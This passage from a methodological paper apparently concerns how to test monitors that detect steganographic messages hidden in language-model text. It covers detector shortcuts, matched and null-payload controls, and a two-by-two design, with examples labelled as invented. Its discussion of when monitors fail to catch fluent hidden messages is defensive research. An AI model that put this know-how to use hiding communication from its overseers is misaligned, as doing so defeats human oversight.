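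The classifier succeeded because the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses to order had fallen into habits. Their contradictions often contained negations such as "nobody" or "never", and their hypotheses implied by the premise tended to use general words such as "outdoors". When Gururangan and colleagues kept only the SNLI test items that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong, the accuracy of the best of the three full models they tested fell from about 87% to about 73%. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) extended the check to ten datasets. On several of them, a model given only the hypothesis clearly beat always giving the most common answer, and on SNLI it reached about 69%.

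An encoding scheme can leave patterns in stegotexts, much as the crowd workers left them in hypotheses. The parallel is not exact, because awkward wording can be a consequence of encoding, whereas nobody can properly judge an inference without the premise. A monitor's success can therefore be legitimate even when a surface baseline does well, but the strong baseline limits what that success shows. The full models still did far better than chance, at 73%, on the items that the shortcut could not solve.

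### Human covers and machine stegotexts

Word probabilities are the most obvious cue for a trained classifier. Yi, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Language Model for Efficient Linguistic Steganalysis*, trained a small neural language model on film reviews, used it to write stegotexts, and compared 1,000 of them at each payload rate with 1,000 real reviews. Perplexity differed enough between the two groups that a simple threshold could separate most of the texts. The difference appeared with a network trained on 10,000 covers but not with one that had random weights.

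This suggested a way to build a better classifier. Yi and colleagues first trained a network on covers alone, so that it learned what ordinary reviews or tweets look like, and then trained it further to tell covers from stegotexts. Accuracy was about 90% to 96% across several schemes and payload rates. The preparation helped only a little, and even a much simpler network with a single hidden layer did well. These are the results for one scheme on film reviews:

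| Payload, bits per word | Single hidden layer | Recurrent network | Same network, first trained on covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.7% | 95.4% | 96.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 94.1% | 95.2% |
| 3 | 80.5% | 91.5% | 93.4% |

All three classifiers did worse as the payload grew. If they were detecting the message itself, a larger message should be easier to find. As with RNN-Stega, a small payload probably leaves the text more predictable than real reviews, because the message bits only choose a group of words and the model always picks its best word from that group. The classifiers probably detected this predictability, which is an effect of the scheme but has little to do with how much it hides.

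A larger problem with these figures is that people wrote all the covers and a neural network wrote all the stegotexts, so the classifiers could have learned to recognise machine writing rather than steganography. Their accuracy alone doesn't show which they learned.

Bai and colleagues provide clearer evidence on this point, although they did not set out to. They fine-tuned Llama-7B, an open model from 2023, to answer in words whether a text was steganographic, training it on 60% of the 20,000 texts in each dataset. It reached 89% to 91% accuracy on film reviews, 88% to 90% on news and 78% to 82% on tweets. Seven older classifiers did worse on every dataset.

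The older classifiers did best on Huffman coding, as expected from its unusual perplexity. On film reviews, the best of them reached 82% accuracy for Huffman coding and 74% for arithmetic coding, while Llama reached 91% and 89%. Llama must therefore have used a cue that stegotexts from both schemes share, and GPT-2 wrote all of them.

Bai and colleagues then trained a general version on 15,000 covers and 15,000 stegotexts from two schemes and tested it on Discop, a scheme that was not in its training data. Discop, which Ding and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes shifted copies of the model's probability distribution and uses the message to choose between them. Each token still appears with exactly the probability the model gives it. The general version caught about 76% of the Discop texts and wrongly flagged 5.3% of the human film reviews, for an overall accuracy of 85.4%.

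If Discop worked as its designers proved, its output had the same distribution as ordinary text from the same generator, so the hidden message can't explain the detector's success. The detector should also flag about 76% of that ordinary text, but the test omitted this obvious control. Pang (2024), in *A Plug-and-Play Method for Improving Imperceptibility and Capacity*, likewise attributes the gap between distribution-preserving stegotexts and human covers to the language models themselves.

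Bai and colleagues believe that their detector judges how fluent and sensible a text is. This has some support, since among sentences of the same length, those with lower perplexity were more likely to fool the detector. The general version's false alarms also suggest that it uses oddness as a cue. It flagged 5.3% of film reviews and 12.4% of news sentences, but 21.7% of tweets, which are often fragments of casual speech. However, tweets are also very short, and short texts provide less evidence of any kind. The fine-tuned models' accuracy was below 80% for sentences of fewer than ten tokens and 90% or more for those above 20.

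The picture changes when the same model writes both classes. Huang, Just and colleagues (2024), in *OD-Stega*, fine-tuned a newer Llama model with the same kind of question and answer. This time the covers were ordinary Llama 2 output and the stegotexts were Llama 2 output with arithmetic coding:

| | Film-review test by Bai and colleagues | Test by Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Author of covers | People | Llama 2 |
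| Author of stegotexts | GPT-2 | Llama 2 |
| Fine-tuned detector | Llama-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Training texts | 12,000 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy on arithmetic coding | 89.4% | 49.8% |

The detector in the second test flagged 248 of 500 stegotexts and 250 of 500 covers. With 1,000 test texts, the margin of error is about three percentage points.

The comparison is only suggestive, because the writing model and the amount of training data changed along with the covers. The smaller training set may matter less than it seems, since the second detector went through its 1,000 texts ten times, whereas the first beat the older classifiers after one pass through its 12,000. More recent results with same-model covers fit the same pattern. In 2026, Yan and Murawaki's classifiers also stayed at chance on schemes that preserve the model's probabilities, while Dimgba and Williams's detector did very well on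 a scheme that disturbs them.

Huang and colleagues also showed that this kind of detector can learn to detect a disturbance when there is one. Their method departs from the model's probabilities to fit in more bits, and a parameter C sets how far. They trained detectors on 4,000 ordinary texts and on stegotexts with C between 0.01 and 0.1. The Llama detector exceeded 70% accuracy once C was above 0.05. As C approached zero, the rate at which it flagged stegotexts approached its rate for ordinary output. This makes the 49.8% result more credible, although that result came from a detector trained separately on far less data.

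Even here, the detector probably did not respond to the message. Huang and colleagues prove that one version of their method is equivalent to raising the model's temperature by an amount that varies from token to token. Text generated at the raised temperature without a message would have almost the same distribution, so a detector trained on this version would presumably flag it almost as often as text with a message.

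### A network that learned the key

Pibre, Pasquet and colleagues (2015), in *Deep learning is a good steganalysis tool when embedding key is reused*, tested whether neural networks could detect steganography in images better than the standard detector of the time, which computed 34,671 hand-designed statistics for each image. They cut 10,000 greyscale photographs into quarters to make 40,000 covers, then used a program that simulates S-UNIWARD, a well-known hiding scheme that changes pixels slightly, to make a matching stego image for each one. The payload was 0.4 bits per pixel. The networks trained on 60,000 images. The reported results for the standard detector come from a version that trained on only 10,000, but a version that trained on 60,000 did about as well. Each test used 10,000 new images, and the experiment ran ten times.

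The standard detector was wrong on 24.67% of the images, compared with 50% for guessing. The best neural network was wrong on only 7.4%. Its results seemed even more impressive in a second test. Detectors often fail on images from unfamiliar cameras, so Pibre and colleagues collected 1,008 photographs from six cameras that weren't used for the training set. The standard detector did little better than guessing, with an error of 48.29%, while the network's error was 5.16%.

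Both results depended on an error in the setup, which Pibre and colleagues acknowledge in their title. The simulator had used the same secret key for every image. The key sets the pseudo-random numbers that help determine which pixels change, so reusing it tended to put the changes in the same places in every image. Pibre and colleagues counted the changes and found that some positions never changed and others changed almost every time. The network could therefore learn which positions were likely to change. The standard detector gained little from the mistake because it collects statistics over the whole image and mostly ignores position.

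Pibre and colleagues repeated the test with a different key for each image:

| Detector | Familiar cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Standard detector, one key | 24.67% error | 48.29% error |
| Network, one key | 7.4% error | 5.16% error |
| Network, varied keys | 45.31% error | 42.07% error |
| Larger network, varied keys | 38.10% error | 48.99% error |

The network lost almost all its skill. A larger network did somewhat better on familiar cameras but still did far worse than the standard detector, and on new cameras it performed close to chance.

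The map of positions is the same whatever camera took the picture, so success on new cameras was weaker evidence of a general ability than it seemed. A test on new material rules out only shortcuts specific to the old material. A shortcut that comes from the encoding program will carry over to every new dataset. The same caution applies to Bai and colleagues' general detector, which reached 94% to 98% accuracy on a film-review collection absent from its training data, because those stegotexts were again machine-written and the covers were not.

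Pibre and colleagues had also tried more than 40 network designs, and the one that performed best was suited to the artifact. Most image networks contain pooling steps, which average neighbouring values and so blur exact positions. Removing these steps improved the results by more than eight percentage points, which makes sense if position was the main cue. Pibre and colleagues warn that the mistake is easy to make with a publicly available version of the S-UNIWARD program, and they suspect that an earlier study by Qian and colleagues had the same problem.

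A text experiment can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a researcher uses one key and one prompt throughout, and every payload begins with the same header. The encrypted bits then begin identically, so arithmetic coding produces the same opening words in every stegotext. A classifier can detect the stegotexts from those words alone. To prevent this, the researcher can draw a new key, payload and prompt for each text. If the test set comes from someone else, the researcher can check whether the monitor still works on stegotexts made with new keys.

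### Language models as judges

A language model can also serve as a monitor without special training, by answering a question about the text. Bai and colleagues tried this with two open models before fine-tuning them. Llama-7B scored between 49% and 54% across their datasets, and Bloomz-7B1 between 43% and 56%. They also list scores of 49% to 70% for ChatGPT with 32 solved examples in the prompt. These models are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of what a current model would notice.

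A poor score can also come from the format of the answer. When Bai and colleagues fine-tuned Bloomz on tweets with a bare prompt and the labels "steganographic" and "non-steganographic", its accuracy was 68.8%. With 1 and 0 as the labels, it fell to exactly 50%. Llama's accuracy hardly changed, going from 80.5% to 79.9%. If a language model fails as a judge, researchers should try several ways of asking before concluding that it cannot detect the difference.

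The wording of the question matters even more for interpreting a good score. Huang and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to act as a human evaluator and decide whether a person had probably written each text. They counted a "yes" as a verdict that the text was not steganographic. The share of "yes" answers fell as the encoding departed further from Llama 2's probabilities. It was also lower for 100-token texts than for 25-token texts, and this gap widened as the departure grew.

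Huang and colleagues use these ratings to measure naturalness. The ratings don't test whether GPT-4 can detect hidden messages, because nobody asked it about them. A language model wrote every text, with or without a payload, so the correct answer to whether a human wrote it was always "no". The texts with large departures look strange. One continuation of a weather forecast contains the words "AFAIK no Co2 Med Decision Don". A reader who doesn't suspect a hidden message can still judge that a human didn't write this.

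One can also judge texts by a language model's probabilities, without asking the model a question. Norelli and Bronstein took three Reddit texts, one of average probability and two near opposite ends of the range, and for each one made 100 stegotexts that hide it. They report that choosing the text with the highest probability under a language model usually picks out the original from its stegotexts. They give no success rate, and for some prompts the stegotexts were about as probable as the original.

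The monitor in this comparison has both the hidden text and the stegotext, but a real monitor would have only the stegotext. The stegotexts' probabilities fell within the range of ordinary Reddit posts, so a fixed threshold would miss many stegotexts or flag many real posts. The finding does not establish that a language model can tell from one text alone that it contains a hidden message.

### What a judge's reasons can prove

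Language-model judges often explain their verdicts, but the explanation may not give the actual cause. Suppose a judge flags the recipe with the forced word "hewn" and writes that "hewn onion" is an awkward phrase. The researcher can confirm this from the word's surprisal, but the verdict may have depended on something else, such as a machine-like tone throughout the recipe. The judge may have cited the odd phrase only because it was the easiest thing to mention.

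The model's explanation can influence its verdict only if the explanation comes first, because it is then part of the text from which the model produces the verdict. But that text also includes the whole recipe, and some other feature of the recipe may have influenced the verdict more than the one the explanation cites.

Replacing the phrase a judge cites can test whether it affected the verdict. For example, a researcher could replace "hewn" with "diced" and revise the codebook so that "diced" stands for the same bit, which keeps the payload the same. The judge then evaluates the new version without seeing the old one. Suppose the judge had flagged 60 stegotexts and cited a particular phrase in each. If it flags only 12 after the replacements, the phrases were necessary for most of the verdicts. If it still flags 55, most of the phrases were not necessary, even if the explanations sounded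 sensible. Some verdicts may change by chance, so the researcher should also run the unaltered texts through the judge a second time.

In an equally useful reverse experiment, the researcher puts "hewn onion" into ordinary recipes that carry no message. If the judge now flags them, the phrase alone is enough to trigger an alarm. It also helps to read the judge's explanations for covers. If they cite awkward wording in half the covers, the same explanation for a stegotext is little evidence that the judge detected the encoding.

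A judge's explanation is stronger evidence when it contains information that only the hidden message could provide. Suppose the payload was four random letters, and the judge correctly states that the first letters of four sentences spell it out. A blind guess would be right only about once in 457,000 attempts, so this is good evidence that the judge recovered the message. A complaint about awkward wording cannot show this, even if an experiment confirms that the wording caused the verdict.

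## Building ordinary texts that match the encoded ones in fluency

To find out which difference between covers and stegotexts explains a monitor's score, researchers can choose covers that remove the differences one at a time.

### Six controls, from weakest to strongest

| Control | Differences it removes | Differences it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written text | Topic and format, if the source is well chosen | Author, sampling settings, fluency, encoding |
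| Ordinary output of the same model | Author | Prompt, length, sampling settings, fluency, encoding |
| Same model, prompt, length and sampling settings | Topic, length, temperature | Loss of fluency from encoding, other traces of the scheme |
| Rewrite by the same model with no encoding instruction | Content, and the style that comes from rewriting | Effects of the instruction and of the encoding |
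| Covers matched on perplexity and its spikes | Overall and local improbability | Which words are improbable, other traces of the scheme |
| Null-payload control | Everything the encoding constraint does to the text | The message itself |

Human-written text is the most common control and the weakest. In *Frustratingly Easy Edit-based Linguistic Steganography with a Masked Language Model* (2021), GPT-2 generated stegotexts by continuing news articles. These were "excessively easy" for classifiers to tell from real news, presumably because GPT-2 had been trained on web pages. The experiment therefore switched to cover texts from a web corpus, which are closer to GPT-2's usual output but still written by people.

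*TI-StegoAlign* (Zhou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) also appears to have used the original human texts as covers. It trained three detectors on 10,000 pairs for each encoding method and each type of text. On Discop, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, the detectors averaged 73.8% accuracy. They had probably learned to recognise the writing of Llama 3.1, the model that produced the stegotexts, much as Bai and colleagues' detector seems to have learned to recognise GPT-2's.

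Using ordinary output from the same model removes that explanation, but only partly if the sampling settings differ. Zhou and colleagues' generator used a temperature of 0.9 and a penalty on repeated words. It sampled only from the 50 most probable tokens, narrowed to the smallest set that held 92% of the probability. If the ordinary texts drew on the model's full vocabulary, they would contain rare words that the encoded texts could not. Matching the prompt, the length and every sampling setting closes this gap.

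A scheme that preserves the model's probabilities needs no further matching. If a monitor still does clearly better than chance, the researcher should look for a mistake in the setup, such as a stopping rule that differs between the encoded and ordinary texts.

The rewriting control is for schemes that start from an existing text. Suppose a model receives a summary of a loan application and rewrites it with a code inside. If the ordinary texts are the original summaries, a monitor can succeed by recognising paraphrase. The same model should therefore produce the ordinary texts by rewriting the same summaries under the same instruction, without the sentence about the code. The two sets may still differ in style, because a model may write longer sentences when it needs room for a code.

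A researcher can also make covers by having the model rewrite the finished stegotexts, but has to run the decoder on these covers too, to confirm that the messages are gone. In Dimgba and Williams's tests, rewriting each text once destroyed all 104 next-token payloads and 103 of the 104 synonym payloads. When the rewriting model sampled its words at random, 10 of 312 rewrites still carried the full synonym payload.

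### Matching perplexity in both directions

A matched cover should have the same perplexity as its stegotext. Xiang and colleagues treat lower perplexity as a sign of lower detection risk, but that is a poor rule for choosing covers because text that is too predictable also stands out.

Zhou and colleagues measure this with the normalised perplexity deviation:

PPL* = |PPL_stego − PPL_cover| / PPL_cover.

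If the cover has a perplexity of 100, a stegotext at 120 and one at 80 both have a deviation of 0.2. Dividing by the cover's perplexity lets us compare kinds of text with very different perplexities, such as tweets and news, which averaged 867 and 109 under GPT-2.

A single average of this measure can hide large differences between types of text. Zhou and colleagues' own method had the best overall deviation of the six they compared, at 0.429. Its deviation was 0.005 for news and 0.180 for film reviews, but 1.102 for tweets, where it was the worst of the six.

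The paper is also unclear about whether the formula compares individual pairs of texts or group averages. The main text defines the deviation with one perplexity for the stegotexts and one for the covers, while the appendix computes it for each pair of texts and then averages. If the news figure came from individual pairs, the typical stegotext's perplexity would have been within about half a percent of its reference text's. That is hard to believe for texts of about 30 tokens, so the figure probably compares group averages, which can be close even when the individual texts have very different perplexities.

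The absolute value doesn't show whether the stegotexts had higher or lower perplexity than the covers, which would be opposite artifacts. If the figures compare averages, Discop's 0.946 on tweets could mean that the stegotexts had nearly twice the covers' perplexity or only about 5% of it.

Average surprisal, the base-two logarithm of perplexity, is easier to match. It is 1 bit higher for a stegotext with twice its cover's perplexity and 1 bit lower for one with half. The normalised deviations in these cases are 1 and 0.5, so that measure penalises smooth text less than awkward text.

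### The matching procedure

The researcher first chooses the models that will score fluency. At least two are useful, one for pairing the texts and one for checking the pairs, and neither should be closely related to the monitor. The researcher must score stegotexts and covers in the same way. If the input includes the prompt when a model scores a stegotext, it must also include the prompt when the model scores the cover, because a prompt makes the words that follow it more predictable.

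The next step is to set tolerances for average surprisal, largest surprisal and length before anyone has seen the monitor's scores. When Zhou and colleagues selected stegotexts to train on, they accepted perplexities from 60 to 150 for news and from 100 to 3,000 for tweets. These ranges may be reasonable for selecting training examples, but they would be far too loose for matching. A news stegotext at 150 could be paired with a cover at 60, and a monitor could separate them by perplexity alone.

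To find the pairs, the researcher has the model write many ordinary texts for each prompt, perhaps twenty, and takes the one closest to the stegotext within the tolerances. If none is awkward enough, it is better to generate more texts than to raise the temperature. A higher temperature would produce more awkward texts, but it would also bring back a difference in sampling settings that an earlier control had removed. If the larger pool still contains no match, the stegotext should stay unmatched.

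After pairing, the researcher checks that the two groups are balanced. Each surface measurement, used alone as a detection score, should have an AUROC near 0.5, and so should a classifier trained on all of them. The check should include properties not used for pairing, such as punctuation and vocabulary. Bai and colleagues mention two datasets with similar sentence lengths and perplexities but quite different content, so matching on those two measures is not enough.

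Every stegotext must also decode from the exact text that the monitor will see. Zhou and colleagues show how much this matters for Adaptive Dynamic Grouping (ADG) and Discop:

| | ADG | Discop |
|---|---|---|
| Bits recovered from the sender's own tokens | 99.9% | 98.6% |
| Bits recovered from the finished text | 77.3% | 83.2% |
| Complete messages recovered from the finished text | 72.9% | 72.8% |

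The losses come from the tokenisation problem described earlier. A researcher who decodes from the sender's tokens would count all these texts as successful, although more than a quarter fail to deliver the full message.

Finally, the researcher reports what was discarded and why. Dimgba and Williams do this well. They planned 480 encodings, of which 423 worked, and they account for the other 57. Their main comparison uses only the 104 of 160 responses for which all three encoding methods worked, a group they describe as conditioned on feasibility.

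### An invented example with seven recipes

The following numbers are made up. A researcher has seven recipes, each about 60 tokens long, that carry a message in a synonym code. A late edit changed one of the codebook words in the cake recipe, so it does not decode and the researcher excludes it. For each of the other six, the same model writes twenty ordinary recipes for the same dish.

The tolerances are 0.2 bits for average surprisal, which corresponds to a perplexity difference of about 15%, and 1 bit for the largest surprisal. The table gives the average surprisal in bits, followed by the largest surprisal in brackets:

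| Recipe | Stegotext | First ordinary recipe | Closest ordinary recipe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | 3.4 (12.1) | 2.6 | 3.3 (11.4) | Kept |
| Bread | 3.1 (10.8) | 2.5 | 3.2 (11.5) | Kept |
| Curry | 3.6 (12.9) | 3.0 | 3.5 (12.0) | Kept |
| Stew | 2.9 (9.7) | 2.7 | 3.0 (10.4) | Kept |
| Salad | 3.3 (13.0) | 2.8 | 3.3 (8.2) | Dropped |
| Omelette | 4.6 (15.2) | 3.2 | 3.9 (12.6) | Dropped |

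If the researcher had used the first ordinary recipe for each dish, the stegotext would have had higher average surprisal than the cover text in 33 of 36 possible pairs, an AUROC of 0.92. Any monitor that measures awkwardness would have appeared excellent at detecting stegotext.

Among the four matched recipes, both groups average 3.25 bits of surprisal, and the stegotext is higher in 8 of 16 comparisons, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. For the largest surprisal, the AUROC is 0.56. A real test needs hundreds of matched pairs, because with only four, an AUROC near 0.5 could easily be luck.

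The salad drops out despite identical averages, because its stegotext has one very unlikely word and its cover has none.

Matching also removed two of the six stegotexts that decode. The six average 3.48 bits and the remaining four average 3.25, mainly because the very awkward omelette recipe was one of the two removed. Results for the matched recipes therefore apply to the more fluent part of the scheme's output. The researcher should also report the monitor's results on the two unmatched recipes separately, comparing them with ordinary covers.

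### Controls that follow the code but carry no message

Perplexity matching makes the covers as improbable as the stegotexts, but the improbable words may differ in kind. For example, a cover may contain an unusual ingredient where the stegotext contains a forced synonym. A null-payload control removes this difference too, because its writer follows the same encoding constraint but makes every choice by coin toss.

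When the payload is encrypted, and so looks random, the control and the stegotext have the same distribution. For a payload of n bits, the probability that a stegotext reads exactly x is

P(x) = Σ (1/2ⁿ) · P(x | payload),

where the sum runs over all 2ⁿ possible payloads. Replacing the payload with n actual coin tosses gives the same sum. In the four-token language described earlier, for instance, A's share falls from 50% to 40% whether Alice's bits come from an encrypted letter or a tossed coin.

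No feasible monitor that reads only the text can distinguish stegotexts from null-payload controls, which encode random bits instead of a message. If a monitor flags 4% of ordinary covers, 61% of stegotexts and 62% of null-payload controls, it is detecting the constraint that encoding places on the text rather than the message. If it did separate the stegotexts from the controls, the researcher should suspect a flaw in the test, such as a fixed header in the payload or a stopping rule that applied only to the stegotexts. The controls must therefore pass the same checks as the stegotexts. If each stegotext has to decode correctly and end in a full sentence, each control does too.

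Many published stegotexts are effectively null-payload controls because the bits they hide don't encode a meaningful message. Yan and colleagues describe a uniformly random bit string as the standard secret message for language-model schemes. Yan and Murawaki hid random 128-bit messages, and Dimgba and Williams derived theirs from a hash function, whose output looks random. Success in tests on these texts can show that a monitor detects the constraint that encoding puts on the text, but not that it can read a hidden message.

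The situation is different when the message is readable in the text. Suppose the first letters of eight sentences spell LEAVE NOW. A monitor that reads acrostics should flag this text and pass one written to fit random initials, while a monitor that reacts to strained sentence openings would flag both.

Shuffling the letters of the real message gives a better control than choosing random letters, which would require some sentences to begin with X or Q and might make the control more awkward than the stegotext. Shuffling LEAVE NOW into VEWOALNE, for instance, keeps the same eight initials, so the text is about as difficult to write, but the initials no longer spell anything. If the monitor flags texts that spell LEAVE NOW much more often than texts that spell VEWOALNE, it is responding to the letter order that encodes the message.

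Shuffling also helps with unencrypted messages in a binary code. In the common eight-bit code for English text, every lowercase letter begins with 011, so some positions in the stegotext would always take the same codebook word. A monitor could learn that pattern without decoding the message. Controls that encode the message's shuffled letters would keep the pattern, which random bits would remove.

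### How matching can go wrong

Matching texts with a fluency scorer closely related to the monitor can almost guarantee the test's result. If a researcher matches texts by their GPT-2 perplexity and then tests a monitor that uses GPT-2 perplexity, the monitor will score near 0.5, or chance. A monitor based on another model might still separate the same texts. An unrelated scorer avoids this problem, but texts that match under it may differ under the monitor's own model. The researcher should therefore pair texts using the unrelated scorer and report how closely they match under both models.

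This kind of overlap is easy to introduce by accident. In Dimgba and Williams's experiment, one small Gemma model supplied half of the detector's probability measurements, rewrote the texts and helped judge the quality of the rewrites. They acknowledge that using the same model for rewriting and evaluation makes their quality measures less independent.

The rewriting results above suggest that asking a language model to smooth the stegotexts, instead of finding more awkward covers, would usually destroy the payload. The result would be an ordinary text mislabeled as a stegotext, and a monitor that correctly passed it would be marked wrong. Researchers can catch this mistake by checking that the final version still decodes.

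The same check can also cause a problem by removing some kinds of text more than others. In Zhou and colleagues' test, about 80% of Discop's film reviews delivered the complete message, but only 63% of its tweets did. If a researcher discards the failures but keeps every cover, tweets will make up a larger share of the covers than of the stegotexts, and a monitor can improve its score by learning to recognise tweets. Synonym schemes cause a similar shift because only texts with plenty of codebook words survive. Researchers should therefore remove the matching cover whenever they discard a stegotext.

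Researchers can also match the texts too closely. Norelli and Bronstein's rank-based scheme, for instance, inevitably passes over near-certain words too often. If a researcher selected or constructed covers that did so equally often, a monitor that relied on this cue would fail the test, even though the cue would be present in every real message from that scheme and rare in ordinary text. Epidemiologists call a similar mistake "overmatching".

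Whether to match an artifact depends partly on whether it is incidental or intrinsic. Abrupt endings are incidental, so a test should remove them from the stegotexts or reproduce them in the covers. For an intrinsic artifact, it's better to run the test with and without matching and report both results. The difference shows how much of the monitor's performance depends on that artifact.

### Whether matched covers are unfair to the monitor

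Someone who runs a monitor might object that matched covers make the test unrealistically hard. Most innocent recipes are fluent, but the matched covers come from the most awkward 5%. A monitor that can tell a stilted stegotext from a typical recipe is useful, and scoring it only against awkward recipes doesn't show this.

The objection to matching for fluency is right if the claim is that a monitor catches one scheme, as built, in a particular channel. In that case, the ordinary texts should be a random sample of what people or models send through that channel, including odd texts at their usual rate. Matching them for fluency would underestimate how well the monitor performs there.

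A claim that the monitor would catch other schemes, or fluent messages from a more capable system, calls for the matched test because those messages may not be stilted. The test shows how much detection remains when stiltedness is no longer a clue. If a monitor had an AUROC of 0.95 against typical covers and 0.58 against matched covers, both results would be valid. The 0.95 would describe how well it detects today's awkward stegotexts, while the 0.58 would be a better guide to how it might do without the awkwardness. A claim that the monitor reads the messages should be tested against null-payload or shuffled controls.

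Matched covers are realistic in one respect, since some people's innocent writing is awkward. A random sample of the channel may contain few texts by people who write in a second language or in a hurry, and those few would barely affect the overall false-positive rate. The rate on matched covers gives a better idea of how often the monitor would wrongly flag these writers' texts.

### When training and test covers come from different sources

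Changing the covers can also lower a monitor's score for a reason unrelated to fluency. Image steganography researchers use the term cover-source mismatch when a detector loses accuracy because the test covers come from a different source than its training covers.

Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2024), in *Blind Data Adaptation to tackle Covariate Shift in Operational Steganalysis*, measured the effect on photographs by three Flickr users. They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 pairs of covers and stego images and tested it on 500 pairs. The hiding method and the payload rate were the same throughout, and all the training images had the test images' compression settings. Only the source of the training photographs changed:

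| Test photographs | Trained on the same user's photographs | Trained on a research collection |
|---|---|---|
| Sony camera | 92% | 54% |
| Canon camera | 81% | 50% |
| Nikon camera | 79% | 64% |

The classifier was at or near chance for two of the three users when it was trained on the wrong photographs. Abecidan and colleagues mainly blame image processing, such as noise reduction and sharpening, which alters the faint noise that detectors rely on. Training on a mixture of eight processing styles helped only a little, giving accuracies of 61% for Sony, 52% for Canon and 70% for Nikon. When they adjusted the training images to imitate the test images, accuracy rose to 74% for Sony and 56% for Canon but fell to 62% for Nikon.

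Text detectors face a similar problem. Bai and colleagues trained their models on one dataset and tested them on others. The models did better than the older classifiers used for comparison, but the researchers report that differences between datasets were still a significant challenge.

Cover-source mismatch makes a matched test harder to interpret. Suppose a monitor trained on typical recipes scores 0.95 when distinguishing stegotexts from typical recipes, but 0.58 when distinguishing them from matched ones. The score may have dropped because awkwardness no longer separates stegotexts from covers, or because the matched recipes are unlike any covers the monitor has seen. To find out which, the researcher can train a second copy of the monitor on matched pairs and test it on new ones. If the copy reaches 0.85, the stegotexts still contain a cue that the original had not learned to use. If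 it stays near 0.58, and the same training method succeeds on a scheme with a known disturbance, the original monitor was probably detecting mostly awkwardness.

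## Separating the effect of fluency from the effect of the message

Matched covers show whether a monitor still works once awkwardness is no longer a clue, but not how much awkwardness contributes by itself or whether a message makes more difference in fluent text than in awkward text. A researcher can measure these effects separately with a two-by-two experiment that uses awkward stegotexts, fluent stegotexts, awkward covers and fluent covers.

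Many tests include only awkward stegotexts and fluent covers. The message and the awkwardness then always occur together, so no statistical method can determine which of them caused the monitor to flag a text. Awkward covers are the group most often missing. Dimgba and Williams, for example, compared encoded responses with clean responses from the same models, but none of the clean responses were deliberately awkward.

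### A precedent from another kind of detector

A similar problem arose in research on whether language models can tell a test from real use. Researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. The probes did well, but benchmark questions have a rigid format, such as four lettered answers, that user requests rarely have.

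Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied the two properties separately. To fill one missing group, the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote user requests in benchmark format. For the other, the opening lines of dialogues from a reasoning dataset stood in for casually worded test items. The table gives the share of texts that a probe classified as tests:

| Text | Probe with the usual training | Probe trained on all four groups |
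|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual test items | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe responded almost entirely to format. Benchmark format raised the share by about 97 points on average, and a real test origin raised it by about 2. Training on all four groups reversed the pattern, but this doesn't quite prove that the retrained probe recognises tests. All the casual test items came from one dataset, so the probe may have learned what that dataset's dialogues look like.

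The rewriting also introduced an artifact, because DeepSeek-V3 sometimes filled in an answer to the question it had written. The usual probe classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests before Devbunova removed these answers, and 94% to 95% afterwards. Anyone who makes the missing group by rewriting should therefore check for traces of the rewriting.

### Making and checking the four groups

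A researcher can get awkward covers by selecting a model's most awkward ordinary outputs, using null-payload controls, or deliberately damaging fluent covers. To damage a cover, the researcher replaces about as many words as the scheme would, using substitutes about as improbable as the scheme's but choosing them without the codebook.

The choice of control determines what the experiment measures. With null-payload controls and an encrypted payload, the message effect should be zero. Covers selected or damaged to match the awkwardness of the stegotexts share only that awkwardness with them, so comparing the two shows whether the monitor responds to any other trace of the scheme, such as a codebook's overuse of "diced". The "message effect" in this comparison is the effect of encoding at a given level of fluency, and it doesn't imply that the monitor can read the hidden message.

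Researchers can get fluent stegotexts by improving a scheme's codebook or by selecting its most fluent outputs. Hiding fewer bits per token also makes text more fluent, but the monitor might then flag it less often because the payload is smaller. The fluent and awkward stegotexts should therefore carry the same number of bits in the same number of tokens. If awkwardness is intrinsic to a scheme, the scheme may produce no fluent stegotexts at that rate, and the full experiment is then impossible.

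Confirming that a cover has no message is harder than checking that a stegotext decodes, because many decoders return some bits for almost any text. In Dimgba and Williams's experiment, after a language model had rewritten the next-token stegotexts, the decoder still returned 946 bits that could be compared with the original payloads. Of these, 469 (49.6%) were correct, about what chance would give. It is therefore more useful to check whether the bits decoded from a whole group of covers match the intended payloads more than half the time. A match in one text is weak evidence if the payload is short, since a random one-bit payload will match about half of all covers that decode.

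The two awkward groups should also match each other in length, average surprisal and largest surprisal, and so should the two fluent groups. Perplexity misses some kinds of awkwardness, so it helps to have readers rate how awkward the texts are without knowing which carry messages. Awkwardness still includes rare words, strained syntax and abrupt changes of subject, and the experiment estimates only their combined effect. *SameFact* (2026), which uses a two-by-two design to study how AI agents respond to safety information, includes the same caution about one of its factors, which combines several cues in the prompt.

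### An invented example with 800 texts

The following numbers are made up. A researcher gives a monitor 200 texts from each group, using damaged recipes as the awkward covers, and records how often it raises an alarm:

| | Awkward | Fluent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 82% | 14% | 68 points |
| No message | 76% | 5% | 71 points |
| Difference | 6 points | 9 points | |

The usual comparison between awkward stegotexts and fluent covers, 82% against 5%, suggests that a message raises the flag rate by 77 points. The other two groups show that this is wrong. The average effects, calculated as in *SameFact*, are

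awkwardness: ½ × [(82 − 14) + (76 − 5)] = 69.5 points,

message: ½ × [(82 − 76) + (14 − 5)] = 7.5 points.

The two averages always add up to the usual comparison, so about 90% of the monitor's apparent success comes from awkwardness.

The researcher needs a margin of error to judge whether the 7.5 points could be due to chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a rate p measured on n independent texts as √(p(1 − p)/n). For the four groups, this is 2.7, 2.5, 3.0 and 1.5 points. The standard error of the average effect is half the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 2.5 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 2.6 to 12.4 points.

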